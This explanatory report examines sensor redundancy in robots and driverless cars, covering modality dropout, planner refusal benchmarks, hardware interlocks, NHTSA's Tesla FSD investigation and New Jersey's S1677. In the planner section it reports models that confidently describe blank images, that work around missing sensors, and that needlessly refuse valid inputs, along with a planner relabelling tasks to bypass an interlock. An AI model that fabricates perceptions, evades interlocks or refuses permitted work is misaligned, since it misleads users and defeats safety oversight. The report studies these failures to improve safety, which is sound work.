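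Real inputs differ in more than size, but a network similarly learns to use an input sooner if its useful patterns are easier to learn. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a two-armed robot with three cameras, motor-current readings and written instructions. It estimates the network's dependence on each input from its attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation. By this measure, the network depended mostly on vision after ordinary training and little on the other two inputs. Attention is only a rough measure of dependence, particularly here, because an earlier part of the network had already mixed image and language data.

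Training may also neglect an input because it seldom matters in the examples. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, analysed this for models that answer questions about images. Ignoring the image raises the lowest training loss a model can reach by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, V the image, Q the question and H the remaining uncertainty. The difference is the information about the answer that the image adds to the question.

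The same formula applies to a gripper if A is the right action, V the touch reading and Q everything else. Suppose the other inputs determine the right action 98% of the time. In the remaining 2% of decisions, two actions are equally likely given those inputs, and only the touch reading shows which is right. Touch then adds 0.02 × 1 bit, or 0.02 bits per decision on average. Training therefore does little to make the network use touch, even if the gripper is about to crush something in those 2% of decisions.

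### Removing inputs during training

Engineers can counter this with modality dropout, in which the training software randomly withholds whole inputs so that the network has to learn to use the others. In the example with the two weights, if the software withholds the camera in 20% of cases and touch in another 20%, the weights with the lowest average squared error make each input contribute 57% of the correct output. The network then produces 57% of the correct value without the camera, instead of 10%.

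But when both sensors work, the output is 114% of the correct value, so the network has become less accurate in normal use. This happens because it uses the same two weights in every case. A network that also receives a list of the available inputs can treat each case differently, which would remove the error in this example.

Experiments disagree about how much accuracy robots lose. Shikada and colleagues had their robot attempt six tasks, such as folding a towel, five times each. After ordinary training, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with all inputs working. After training in which the software withheld a randomly chosen input in up to 60% of examples, it succeeded in only 4.

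The paper's own method withholds whichever input has the largest share of attention and rewards the network for spreading its attention evenly. With this method, the robot succeeded in 15 attempts. The random version lacked that reward, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes made the difference. The new method failed all five attempts to close a zipper, which the ordinary network managed three times, possibly because precise grasping relies more on vision.

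Jiang, Xu and colleagues found no such loss in simulated kitchens (*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). They trained two copies of a network for another 30,000 steps, one with all its cameras and one with cameras missing in 40% of the examples. With every camera working, the first copy completed 53.2% of 900 scenes and the second 54.0%. The lower rate of removal and an explicit marker for missing cameras may explain why they found no loss, but the robots, tasks and networks also differed.

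### Camera-lidar detectors with a sensor missing

Driverless cars often use networks that combine camera and lidar data to locate vehicles and people. Researchers test these networks by removing or damaging one sensor's data and measuring how much accuracy remains. *SARFusion* (2026) lists bad weather, motion blur, misaligned sensors, missing cameras and missing laser beams among the faults that can severely degrade detection. *MambaFusion* (2025) includes tests without the front camera and with camera and lidar data from different moments. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) narrows the lidar's field of view or deletes half of the laser points on each object.

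*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that fused detectors lose a substantial part of their accuracy when one sensor's data is missing or corrupted, and it proposes an added module to reduce this drop. *MambaFusion* (2026), which describes a different detector from the 2025 one of the same name, gives figures for the complete loss of each sensor. The detector was trained with inputs withheld at a probability of 15%. The table shows how much of its normal score it kept. Mean average precision rewards finding objects without false detections, and the nuScenes detection score also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed.

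| Sensor lost | Mean average precision kept | nuScenes detection score kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cameras | 85.2% | 87.9% |
| Lidar | 67.3% | 79.7% |

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) also found that an older detector coped much better with covered cameras than with a covered lidar. These scores don't test tasks such as reading traffic lights, so they don't show that cameras are dispensable.

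Average scores can't establish the 2026 *MambaFusion* paper's claim that its detector preserves essential safety margins after losing a sensor, because they don't show which pedestrians the detector stopped finding or how close those people were. The detector still outputs a list of objects after losing its lidar, but if a cyclist is missing from that list, the braking software receives the same data as it would on an empty road.

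### Robot arms that lose a sensor

The losses are often far larger when the network itself chooses the robot's movements. Jin and colleagues tested four such networks on a robot arm with a head camera, a wrist camera and two touch pads. The arm had to wipe a whiteboard and move a piece of tofu without destroying it. They ran 20 trials for each condition and left the head camera on throughout. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

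| Network | Wiping, all inputs | Wiping, no touch | Wiping, no wrist camera | Tofu, all inputs | Tofu, no touch | Tofu, no wrist camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTP-1 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 45 | 35 | 0 |
| N₀-VTLA | 15 | 10 | 0 | 65 | 30 | 0 |
| N₀-TWAM | 55 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| CoTacWAM | 80 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 55 | 75 |

The first three networks depended completely on the wrist camera, even though the head camera still covered the scene. N₀-TWAM did almost as well with the tofu without touch data, so touch contributed little to that task. CoTacWAM was trained with some inputs missing, and it lost only ten percentage points without the wrist camera. It lost 20 to 30 points without touch, so the training reduced its dependence on the wrist camera, but it still depended on touch.

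Brief interruptions can be enough to cause failure. Shikada and colleagues set a 10% chance of blanking all three cameras each time the network planned its next few movements. With ordinary training, the robot's successes fell from 14 to 2 out of 30. The robot trained with its dominant input withheld still succeeded 15 times. Each task had only five attempts, so the results for single tasks are unreliable. The test did not cover a long camera failure.

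Jiang and colleagues tested permanent camera loss in two widely studied networks, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They first ran each simulated scene with all cameras working. If the robot succeeded, they repeated the scene from the same starting point and cut off a group of cameras 30%, 45% or 60% of the way through. The table shows the share of earlier successes that the networks repeated in five pick-and-place tasks.

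| Cameras lost | GR00T, lost at 30% | GR00T, lost at 60% | π0.5, lost at 30% | π0.5, lost at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrist camera | 16.3% | 34.1% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Both cameras on the robot's base | 16.5% | 42.4% | 23.9% | 37.5% |
| All cameras | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 8.9% |

Losing the wrist camera harmed π0.5 more than losing both of its other cameras. Training with missing cameras, together with software that generates temporary substitute images, raised GR00T's share after an early wrist-camera loss from 16.3% to 42.3%. With the same changes, π0.5's share in that case fell from 5.9% to 2.7%.

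A camera can also work but have a poor view. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) reports substantial performance losses when objects in the scene block the view. In *See What Matters* (2026), a standard network completed only 18% of long tasks after black images replaced those from its main camera. Jiang and colleagues also cite several benchmarks that move the camera, including COLOSSEUM (2024) and LIBERO-Plus (2026). These tests matter because bumping a camera bracket may shift the view without triggering a fault message.

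None of the three studies that tested camera loss withheld the robot's joint readings, so they don't show what would happen if a robot couldn't sense the position of its arm.

These studies count a robot as robust if it finishes the task without a sensor, whereas the all-channels rule requires it to stop. After Jiang and colleagues' extra training, GR00T repeated 52.8% of its successes with small kitchen appliances even when it lost every camera 60% of the way through. In a real kitchen, the robot would not have seen if someone had put a hand in its way. Training with missing inputs can therefore make a robot more useful but also more likely to continue when it should stop.

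### Three ways to arrange the networks

The warehouse robot's designer could feed the camera and scanner data into one fused network, or give each sensor its own network and let the robot move only if both networks allow it. A third option is to keep the fused network for driving and add a simple monitor that reads the scanner separately and cuts the motors if anything comes too close.

| Event | One fused network | Separate networks, both must permit | Fused network with scanner monitor |
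| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera image turns black | May keep driving | Stops only if the camera network withholds permission | Stops only if the scanner detects an obstacle |
| The network that reads the camera overlooks a person standing in front of the scanner | May hit the person | Stops if the scanner network detects the person | Stops |
| Every network overlooks a wheelchair user because of the same gap in its training data | Hits the person | Hits the person | Stops if the scanner detects the wheelchair |
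| Every network overlooks raised fork tines above the scanner's plane | Hits the tines | Hits the tines | Hits the tines |
| A harmless plastic bag blows past the scanner | May keep driving | May stop | Stops needlessly |

A single fused network can combine weak evidence from several sensors, which may let it detect a person whom no sensor would reveal alone, but it offers no protection against its own errors. Separate networks lose some of that ability but can be checked against each other, though the check is less useful if their errors are correlated. It is better to compare their outputs on a narrow question, such as whether the next two metres are clear, than to compare their plans, because harmless differences between plans can cause needless stops.

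Limited computing power is another obstacle. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to run ensembles of the very large networks that now control general-purpose robots. A second network would have to be much smaller and do less.

A monitor doesn't need a model of the task, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Suppose the fused network overlooks one person in 1,000, and the monitor independently fails to stop the robot for one person in 100,000 within the scanner's view. Both then fail in one of every 100 million encounters with people in view. But if 1% of people are outside the scanner's view, the monitor can't stop the robot for them, and the robot hits about one person in 100,000 overall. Widening the monitor's view would then prevent far more collisions than making its electronics more reliable.

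Simple monitors also can't catch dangers that depend on meaning. A household robot may mix bleach with ammonia without exceeding a speed or force limit. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the safeguards for a general-purpose robot may need an understanding as broad as the robot's own, but such safeguards would no longer be simple. Designers can still use a simple monitor for collisions and a more complex one for other hazards, as long as the complex one can't override the simple one.

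Two of the robot studies contain parts of the third design. CoTacWAM has a small detector, separate from the main network, that uses touch and joint data to recognise a failed attempt. It triggers up to five retries, which raised success at inserting a plug from 50% to 80%. Jiang and colleagues' software compares a predicted wrist image with the real one to check whether its substitute images are still reliable. If they are not, the software stops using them and the robot continues without that view. Neither system stops the robot when it detects a problem.

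These studies didn't compare the three designs on the same robot. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed 324 robot-control models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. They made the assessments with the help of a language model and checked them against expert judgements.

### Can a robot driven by a language model refuse?

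Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a spoken or written request and a camera image into a list of actions. If a sensor is missing, the robot must detect this and report it to the planner. The planner must then identify that the task needs that sensor and refuse the task, and the refusal must prevent the movement.

The planner may not notice missing sensor data. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given an entirely black image and a sentence about basketball players explained its answer by describing two people in basketball jerseys. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the same kind of error, in which models answer confidently, and often correctly, without any image. A robot asked to fetch a red cup might likewise plan a movement towards a cup that its failed camera never recorded.

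In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners refuse requests they can't properly carry out. They paired 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions, about a sixth of which required a sense or ability the robot lacked. In one example, a robot with only a camera and a gripper is asked whether an orange smells bad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 39.0% of all instructions, the highest rate of the six models in the main comparison. Google's specialised robot planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, refused 16.5%.

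In 188 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed squeezing or lifting an object to work out a property the robot had no sensor for. Giving the model more time to reason made it refuse less often, perhaps because it found more of these workarounds.

Adding a rule about when to refuse and a few examples to the prompt raised the robot planner's refusal rate on 1,000 of the tasks from 18.2% with the default prompt to 93.6%. The planner would still try to carry out about one unsuitable request in 16. Every task in the benchmark called for a refusal, so the result doesn't show how often the new prompt would block a reasonable request. The benchmark also used still photographs, and no sensor failed during a task.

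Ahmed and colleagues measured both kinds of error, though with models that answer questions rather than control robots. For each question, they showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B the correct image, a black image or a wrong image. The table compares several ways of making it decline to answer when the image is black or wrong. The external check uses another model, SigLIP, to judge whether the image fits the question.

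| Method | Unsupported answers to blank or wrong images | Needless refusals with the correct image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Prompt to check the image before answering | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Training to decline | 6.0% | 29.2% |
| External check by SigLIP | 6.0% | 25.8% |

The trained model gave the right answer to 45.4% of questions about correct images, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the external check. But in a separate set of tests, the rate of needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

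Training also has to include the right kinds of fault. When the researchers trained the model only on questions with correct images, unsupported answers rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images taught the model to decline to answer when the image was black, but it still gave unsupported answers for more than 90% of the wrong images. If robots learn in the same way, training with missing cameras won't teach them to notice when a camera shows the wrong aisle. Even after training on every kind of fault, the model had the most trouble with wrong images that resembled the right ones.

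A hardware interlock doesn't rely on the planner's judgement. For example, a relay can supply power to the motors only while every required sensor sends a healthy signal. If the planner has no connection to the relay, a misunderstood instruction or a persuasive user can't make it close the circuit. But the interlock is only as reliable as its health test, which a frozen camera image may pass. None of these studies tested an interlock on a robot driven by a language model.

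The interlock can require different sensors for each type of movement, as in the warehouse robot's rules for a missing channel. The part of the system that selects the list of required sensors must then be as trustworthy as the interlock. Otherwise, a planner could relabel "pick up a glass" as "drive" and bypass the requirement for a working touch sensor.

Prompting and training can still help alongside an interlock by getting the planner to refuse a job before it starts, explain which sensor is missing and suggest another way to do the job. They also cover cases that have no interlock. But Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that ask for help too readily can overwhelm their human supervisors.

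### How to test a robot's response to a bad input

A useful test gives each input four kinds of fault in turn and records whether the robot notices, stops or carries on. For the warehouse robot's camera, the tests might look like this:

| Fault | How the tester creates it | What an unsafe robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove | Unplug the camera | Treat the missing image as a dark aisle and keep driving |
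| Freeze | Repeat the last image with new time stamps | Drive towards an obstacle that appeared after that image |
| Delay | Deliver each image half a second late | React one metre too late at 2 m/s |
| Contradict | Replay images of an empty aisle while a dummy stands in front of the robot | Follow the camera and ignore the scanner |

Existing benchmarks cover only some sensor faults. Jiang and colleagues' software can also freeze or delay images, but their official score covers only task success with cameras removed. Where possible, the tester should create the fault at the sensor or its cable. Blanking the data inside the network, as Shikada and colleagues did, bypasses the software meant to detect the fault.

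The tester should also introduce each fault at three points: when the robot is parked, shortly after it starts and midway through the task. A robot may check its camera carefully before it starts but not while it is moving. Jiang and colleagues' method of repeating the same scene with and without the fault is worth copying, because it separates the effect of the fault from the difficulty of the task.

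For every run, the tester records whether the robot identified the faulty input, how long this took, whether it stopped and how far it travelled before stopping. A robot that finishes the task without detecting the fault fails under the all-channels rule, even if it hit nothing. A robot that halts without reporting a fault needs a further check, because its network may have stopped producing useful movements. The tester can restore the input and see whether the robot starts again by itself.

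Runs without faults are just as necessary because they show how often the robot stops needlessly. Without them, a robot that never moves would pass every test.

Five inputs, four faults and three moments make 60 combinations. Running each one 20 times would take 1,200 runs, but 20 runs without a dangerous failure show only that the failure rate is below 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 such runs per combination, or almost 18,000 in all. Testers would have to do most of these in simulation or by replaying recorded sensor data to a robot with its motors disconnected. They can then repeat the combinations that caused problems on the real robot, with a soft dummy in its path and a person at the emergency stop.

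Testers should also disturb inputs in pairs, because one cause can affect several sensors at once. Five inputs form ten pairs, and testers should start with those whose sensors share a cable, a computer or a dusty part of the robot.

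## Should a driverless car be required to carry more than one kind of sensor?

Waymo runs driverless taxis with cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, is examining how Tesla certified its driverless taxi, the Cybercab. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of these cars, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A passenger in a Cybercab can't take over if the cameras stop working properly, so lawmakers have begun to ask whether manufacturers should remain free to choose their sensors.

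### The case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo's sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has fewer sensors than the previous generation but uses the same three kinds. It has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while the previous generation had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars.

Each kind of sensor measures something that the others can only infer or can't detect. Only a camera can detect the colour of a traffic light. But software has to estimate distances from the camera's images, so it may mistake a white lorry against a bright sky for open road. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own light pulses, so it works in the dark and doesn't depend on the contrast between the lorry and the sky. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching, and fog affects it less than it affects cameras or lidar.

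A second kind of sensor can help even if the same conditions sometimes cause both kinds to fail. If fog and glare make a driverless car's cameras miss 100 stopped cars and its radar detects 60 of them, the driverless car has a chance to avoid 60 collisions it could not otherwise foresee.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks driverless cars need lidar as well as cameras to drive safely on New Jersey's roads, according to *أزمة جديدة .. تسلا تواجه مشروع قانون في نيوجيرسي*, an Arabic-language elbalad.news report based on an article in The Verge. He thinks cameras alone are not enough at present, which leaves open whether better software could one day make them sufficient.

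### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's best-known argument for using only cameras is that people drive by sight. Road builders design signs, signals and lane markings for human eyes, and a driverless car needs excellent camera software to obey them, whatever other sensors it has. Cameras can also cover every direction at once, and they don't get tired. If the software could interpret their images as well as an attentive person does, the car might be safer than most drivers.

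The argument depends on that "if". DeMattia's *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech* quotes Koopman's reply that human brains are "fundamentally more powerful than AI because we understand". A driver dazzled by low sun knows that she can't see, so she slows down and lowers the visor. A car that relies on cameras needs some way to detect when they are blinded. People also crash in fog and glare, so matching human eyesight is a modest target for a car that could also have radar.

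Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argues that conflicting data from several sensors can make the system work less well, and this is a real difficulty. Suppose radar signals an obstacle 1,000 times when the cameras show a clear road. Ten of the obstacles are real, and the other 990 signals are echoes from bridges, signs and metal plates in the road. If the car brakes every time, it makes 990 needless stops, any of which could cause a rear-end collision. It could avoid those stops by always relying on its cameras, but then it would gain nothing from the radar.

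Removing the radar ends the disagreements, but the cameras still miss the same ten obstacles. A third kind of sensor, such as lidar, could help decide whether the radar or the cameras are right. The argument that sensors can conflict is therefore stronger against adding one unreliable sensor than against adding two good ones.

The third argument is cost. In 2019 Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said such sensors were expensive and unnecessary. Lidar has become much cheaper since then, but the purchase price is only part of the expense. Ferreira and Fallahi also count the work of integrating, validating and maintaining each sensor. In their illustrative cost model, a radar costs two and a half times as much as a camera, and a lidar costs six times as much as a camera.

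Cost matters for safety because an expensive car may replace fewer human drivers. Suppose people have one serious crash per million miles, camera-only taxis have 0.5, and taxis with three kinds of sensor have 0.4. If the cheaper camera-only taxis replace 100 million miles of human driving a year and the others replace only 60 million, the camera-only taxis prevent 50 serious crashes and the others prevent 36. But if camera-only taxis have 0.9 crashes per million miles, they prevent only ten. The cost argument for allowing camera-only cars therefore works only if they are already much safer than people, which is disputed.

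### Why published crash rates can't settle the dispute

Tesla's crash rate isn't directly comparable with Waymo's, because drivers supervise most Teslas that steer themselves. Suppose a supervised system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 99 out of 100. It then crashes once per million miles. A driverless system that makes a dangerous error every 500,000 miles, with nobody to correct it, crashes twice as often, even though its software is 50 times more reliable.

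The fleets also drive on different roads. Motorways have few pedestrians and no junctions, while a city-centre taxi meets both all day. Comparing each fleet with human drivers on the same roads helps, but the weather, time of day and age of the cars must match too.

The records are also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led Tesla to under-report the kind of crash under investigation. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redactions in federal crash records also limit what the public can learn from them.

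Tesla's Cybercabs should eventually provide a fairer comparison with Waymo's taxis, because neither has a driver to correct errors. NHTSA estimates that there are about 1,000 Cybercabs. If all of them went into service and each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 50 million miles a year. In the US, roughly one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a Cybercab fleet as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have a good chance of going a year without a death. Minor crashes are more frequent and would allow a comparison sooner, but companies may differ in which ones they detect and report.

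Waymo and Tesla differ in their software, maps, maintenance and choice of streets as well as their sensors, so even perfectly accurate crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors. A better experiment would train two versions of one company's software on its recorded drives, one with lidar and radar data and one without, and count the obstacles that each version detects too late for the car to stop. Neither company has much reason to publish such a test if the result would embarrass it.

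### What NHTSA found about Tesla's warnings of poor visibility

The most detailed public evidence about camera-only driving comes from an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla sells it as "Supervised". The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after receiving reports of four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The first stage of the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

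On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

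The investigation concerns the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. Tesla developed this software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

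A warning just before impact is of little use. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stopped lorry. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car covers 45 metres before braking and 64 metres while braking. The warning must therefore come at least 109 metres before the lorry, or about 3.6 seconds before the car would hit it. A driver who has been looking away needs longer.

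Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It apparently would not have changed the other six. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

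In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a different solution, a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the loss of performance from glare. Software that works with raw light measurements may well keep details that ordinary image processing discards. But it can't detect a lorry when dust has blocked the light from it, so this method would at best solve part of the problem.

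NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, put 24 questions to Tesla. Several concern the choice between cameras and other sensors:

- **A document entitled "Radar Saves Us".** Tesla had submitted it during the first stage. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras and asked for related emails, tests and safety assessments. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't reveal what Tesla's engineers concluded.
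- **A milder warning.** In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers.
- **Needless braking.** NHTSA asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla had begun to abandon radar almost two years before that date, so the question suggests that a car can brake needlessly without any conflict between sensors.
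- **Public claims.** The letter quotes 15 statements, among them Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and needless braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article about a crash on 13 October, described the investigation as still under way.

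Nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove on FSD in fog or glare, so nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage, which would help. The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver, which Tesla could in principle correct with better software. The agency hasn't concluded that FSD needs radar.

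The findings are more worrying for a driverless car, which has no driver to warn and has to notice the problem and respond by itself. Radar could help with both tasks, because its disagreement with the cameras could reveal that they had failed, and it could detect the vehicle ahead directly.

### A car with lidar, radar and cameras that still hit a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, it first detected her, despite the darkness, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph. Firm braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in less than three seconds.

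The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle and back. With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated someone who was steadily crossing the road as a series of new objects, some of them stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing.

The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before any hard braking because the system had been producing false alarms. At about 39 mph, the car travelled 17 metres in that second. The safety driver was looking at her phone and took hold of the steering wheel only an instant before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures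 as a contributing factor.

The Tempe crash gives some support to Tesla's point about complexity. Sensor data are useful only if the software interprets them correctly, and a false alarm from any sensor can tempt engineers to make the car slower to react. But no disagreement between the sensors explains the crash. The errors were in the tracking and the rule for braking, and a camera-only car could have had both.

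The test car, a Volvo, also had a second channel, factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with this braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that a simple, separate system with the power to brake would have helped more than another sensor feeding the same software.

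### What New Jersey's bill would require

New Jersey's Senate Bill 1677 would create a three-year pilot programme for cars that can drive without a human driver, and would ban testing or operating them in the state outside the programme. The bill would cover Tesla's Cybercab but not its FSD (Supervised), which needs a driver.

Section 4(e) of the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) requires each car to have a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the camera system fails, so that the car can avoid them on the way to a minimal risk condition. The bill doesn't name lidar, though Popa (2026) describes this as a lidar requirement in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*. Lidar and radar are the obvious pair. Ultrasonic parking sensors would hardly be adequate, since they detect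 objects only within a few metres.

Section 4(e) requires a fallback for the cameras but doesn't require the three kinds of sensor to agree before the car moves, so it is not an all-channels rule. A manufacturer could meet its wording with a car that normally drives on its cameras alone and uses lidar and radar only for an emergency stop. The table compares this minimum with a camera-only car and a car that follows the all-channels rule.

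| Event | Cameras alone | The least that section 4(e) requires | All-channels rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cameras fail, and the car notices | Has to stop without seeing where it is going | Stops, using the other sensors to avoid obstacles | Stops, using the other sensors to avoid obstacles |
| Glare hides a stopped lorry, and the car doesn't notice the glare | Hits the lorry | May hit the lorry, because nothing triggers the fallback | Brakes if lidar or radar detects the lorry |
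| The radar fails in clear weather | Not affected | May continue | Stops |
| The lidar mistakes a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle | Not affected | May continue | Stops needlessly |

The second row describes the kind of failure that NHTSA is investigating. A fallback that waits for the car to declare its cameras faulty won't start if the software misses the fault. Legislators could close this gap by requiring the other sensors to run all the time and to be able to trigger emergency braking on their own. The all-channels rule would close it too, but it would also stop a taxi in traffic whenever a single radar failed, which is itself dangerous.

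The bill's definitions also don't explain what makes two modalities "distinct" or what counts as a failure of the camera system. A thermal camera, which forms images from heat, might count as a separate modality or as part of the camera system. It's unclear whether lidar and radar must each be able to guide the stop alone or may do it together.

The New Jersey bill could be the first in the US to require several kinds of sensor in driverless cars, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Нью-Джерси может запретить работу беспилотников Tesla из-за требований к сенсорам*, a Russian technology news report. Its main sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist, denies that it targets Tesla. He told The Verge that he doesn't think there is enough evidence that "a single sensor with software" can handle the situations that humans can.

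New Jersey's Senate Transportation Committee adopted the current text of S1677 on 11 May 2026 and sent the bill to the Budget and Appropriations Committee. Nowell reports in *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types* that it was still there in early November. New York is considering a similar law, according to elbalad.news. If the two states defined a distinct sensor modality differently, a taxi that crossed the Hudson would have to meet both definitions.

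### Should the law prescribe sensors or results?

A law can require certain hardware, or it can require a result and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. The EU's machinery rules take the second approach to robot controls. DeMattia raises the main objection to requiring hardware, which is that a rigid rule might slow progress as new technologies appear. He therefore welcomes the decision to leave particular sensors out of the New Jersey bill. A hardware rule can also give a false sense of safety, as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe carried lidar, radar and cameras.

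A rule about results is harder to enforce before cars are on the road. The New Jersey bill has such a rule, which requires a car to complete at least 50,000 miles on the state's public roads without a major incident for which it was at fault before the company may remove the human driver. That distance may be too short to reveal a dangerous car. If human drivers cause one injury accident in 50,000 hours, the figure Weast used, they cause about one in 1.5 million miles at an average of 30 mph. A car ten times as dangerous would cause one in 150,000 miles, and it would still have a 72% chance of completing 50,000 miles without any.

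A company would need to drive about 4.5 million miles without its car causing an injury accident to show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers by this measure. A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day could cover that distance in about five months. Waymo or Tesla could do this, but a small company might not be able to, and any company would have to start again after an important change to the software. Deaths are so much rarer that the same kind of test is impractical for them. The difficulty of this testing is the best argument for hardware rules, since an inspector can check for a radar in five minutes.

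Closed-track tests offer a middle way. A tester could cover a moving car's cameras, shine a bright lamp into them or drive the car into artificial fog, with a dummy or a soft model car in its path. The car would pass if it reached a minimal risk condition without hitting anything. A camera-only car would have a fair chance of passing in fog that thickens gradually, because it could notice the fog and slow down while it could still see. It would be much less likely to pass if something covered all of its forward cameras at once, and the tester would have to decide how likely that is on a real road.

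The test also needs numbers, which section 4(e) does not give. If a car's computer takes half a second to react and the car then brakes gently at 3 m/s², it needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 171 metres from 110 km/h. A radar that reliably tracks obstacles at 80 metres would therefore be a good fallback in town but not on a motorway.

It is reasonable to require a second kind of sensor in driverless cars for now, given how late Tesla's software warned drivers in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. The law could exempt a manufacturer whose cars pass the same tests with cameras alone. That would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to do without a fallback, and it would allow for Koopman's position that cameras are not sufficient yet.

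### Working out the sensors from the operating conditions

If the necessary fallback depends on speed and weather, a regulator could start from the conditions a car is designed to drive in (its operational design domain) instead of a fixed list of sensors. Ferreira and Fallahi's method for judging incomplete redundancy starts this way. The designer lists what the car must be able to do in each condition, such as rain or fog, and decides whether it should drive on or only stop safely after each fault. The designer then uses the method's scores to judge whether the remaining hardware is good enough. The method compares costs only among designs that pass, so a saving can't make up for a lack of safety.

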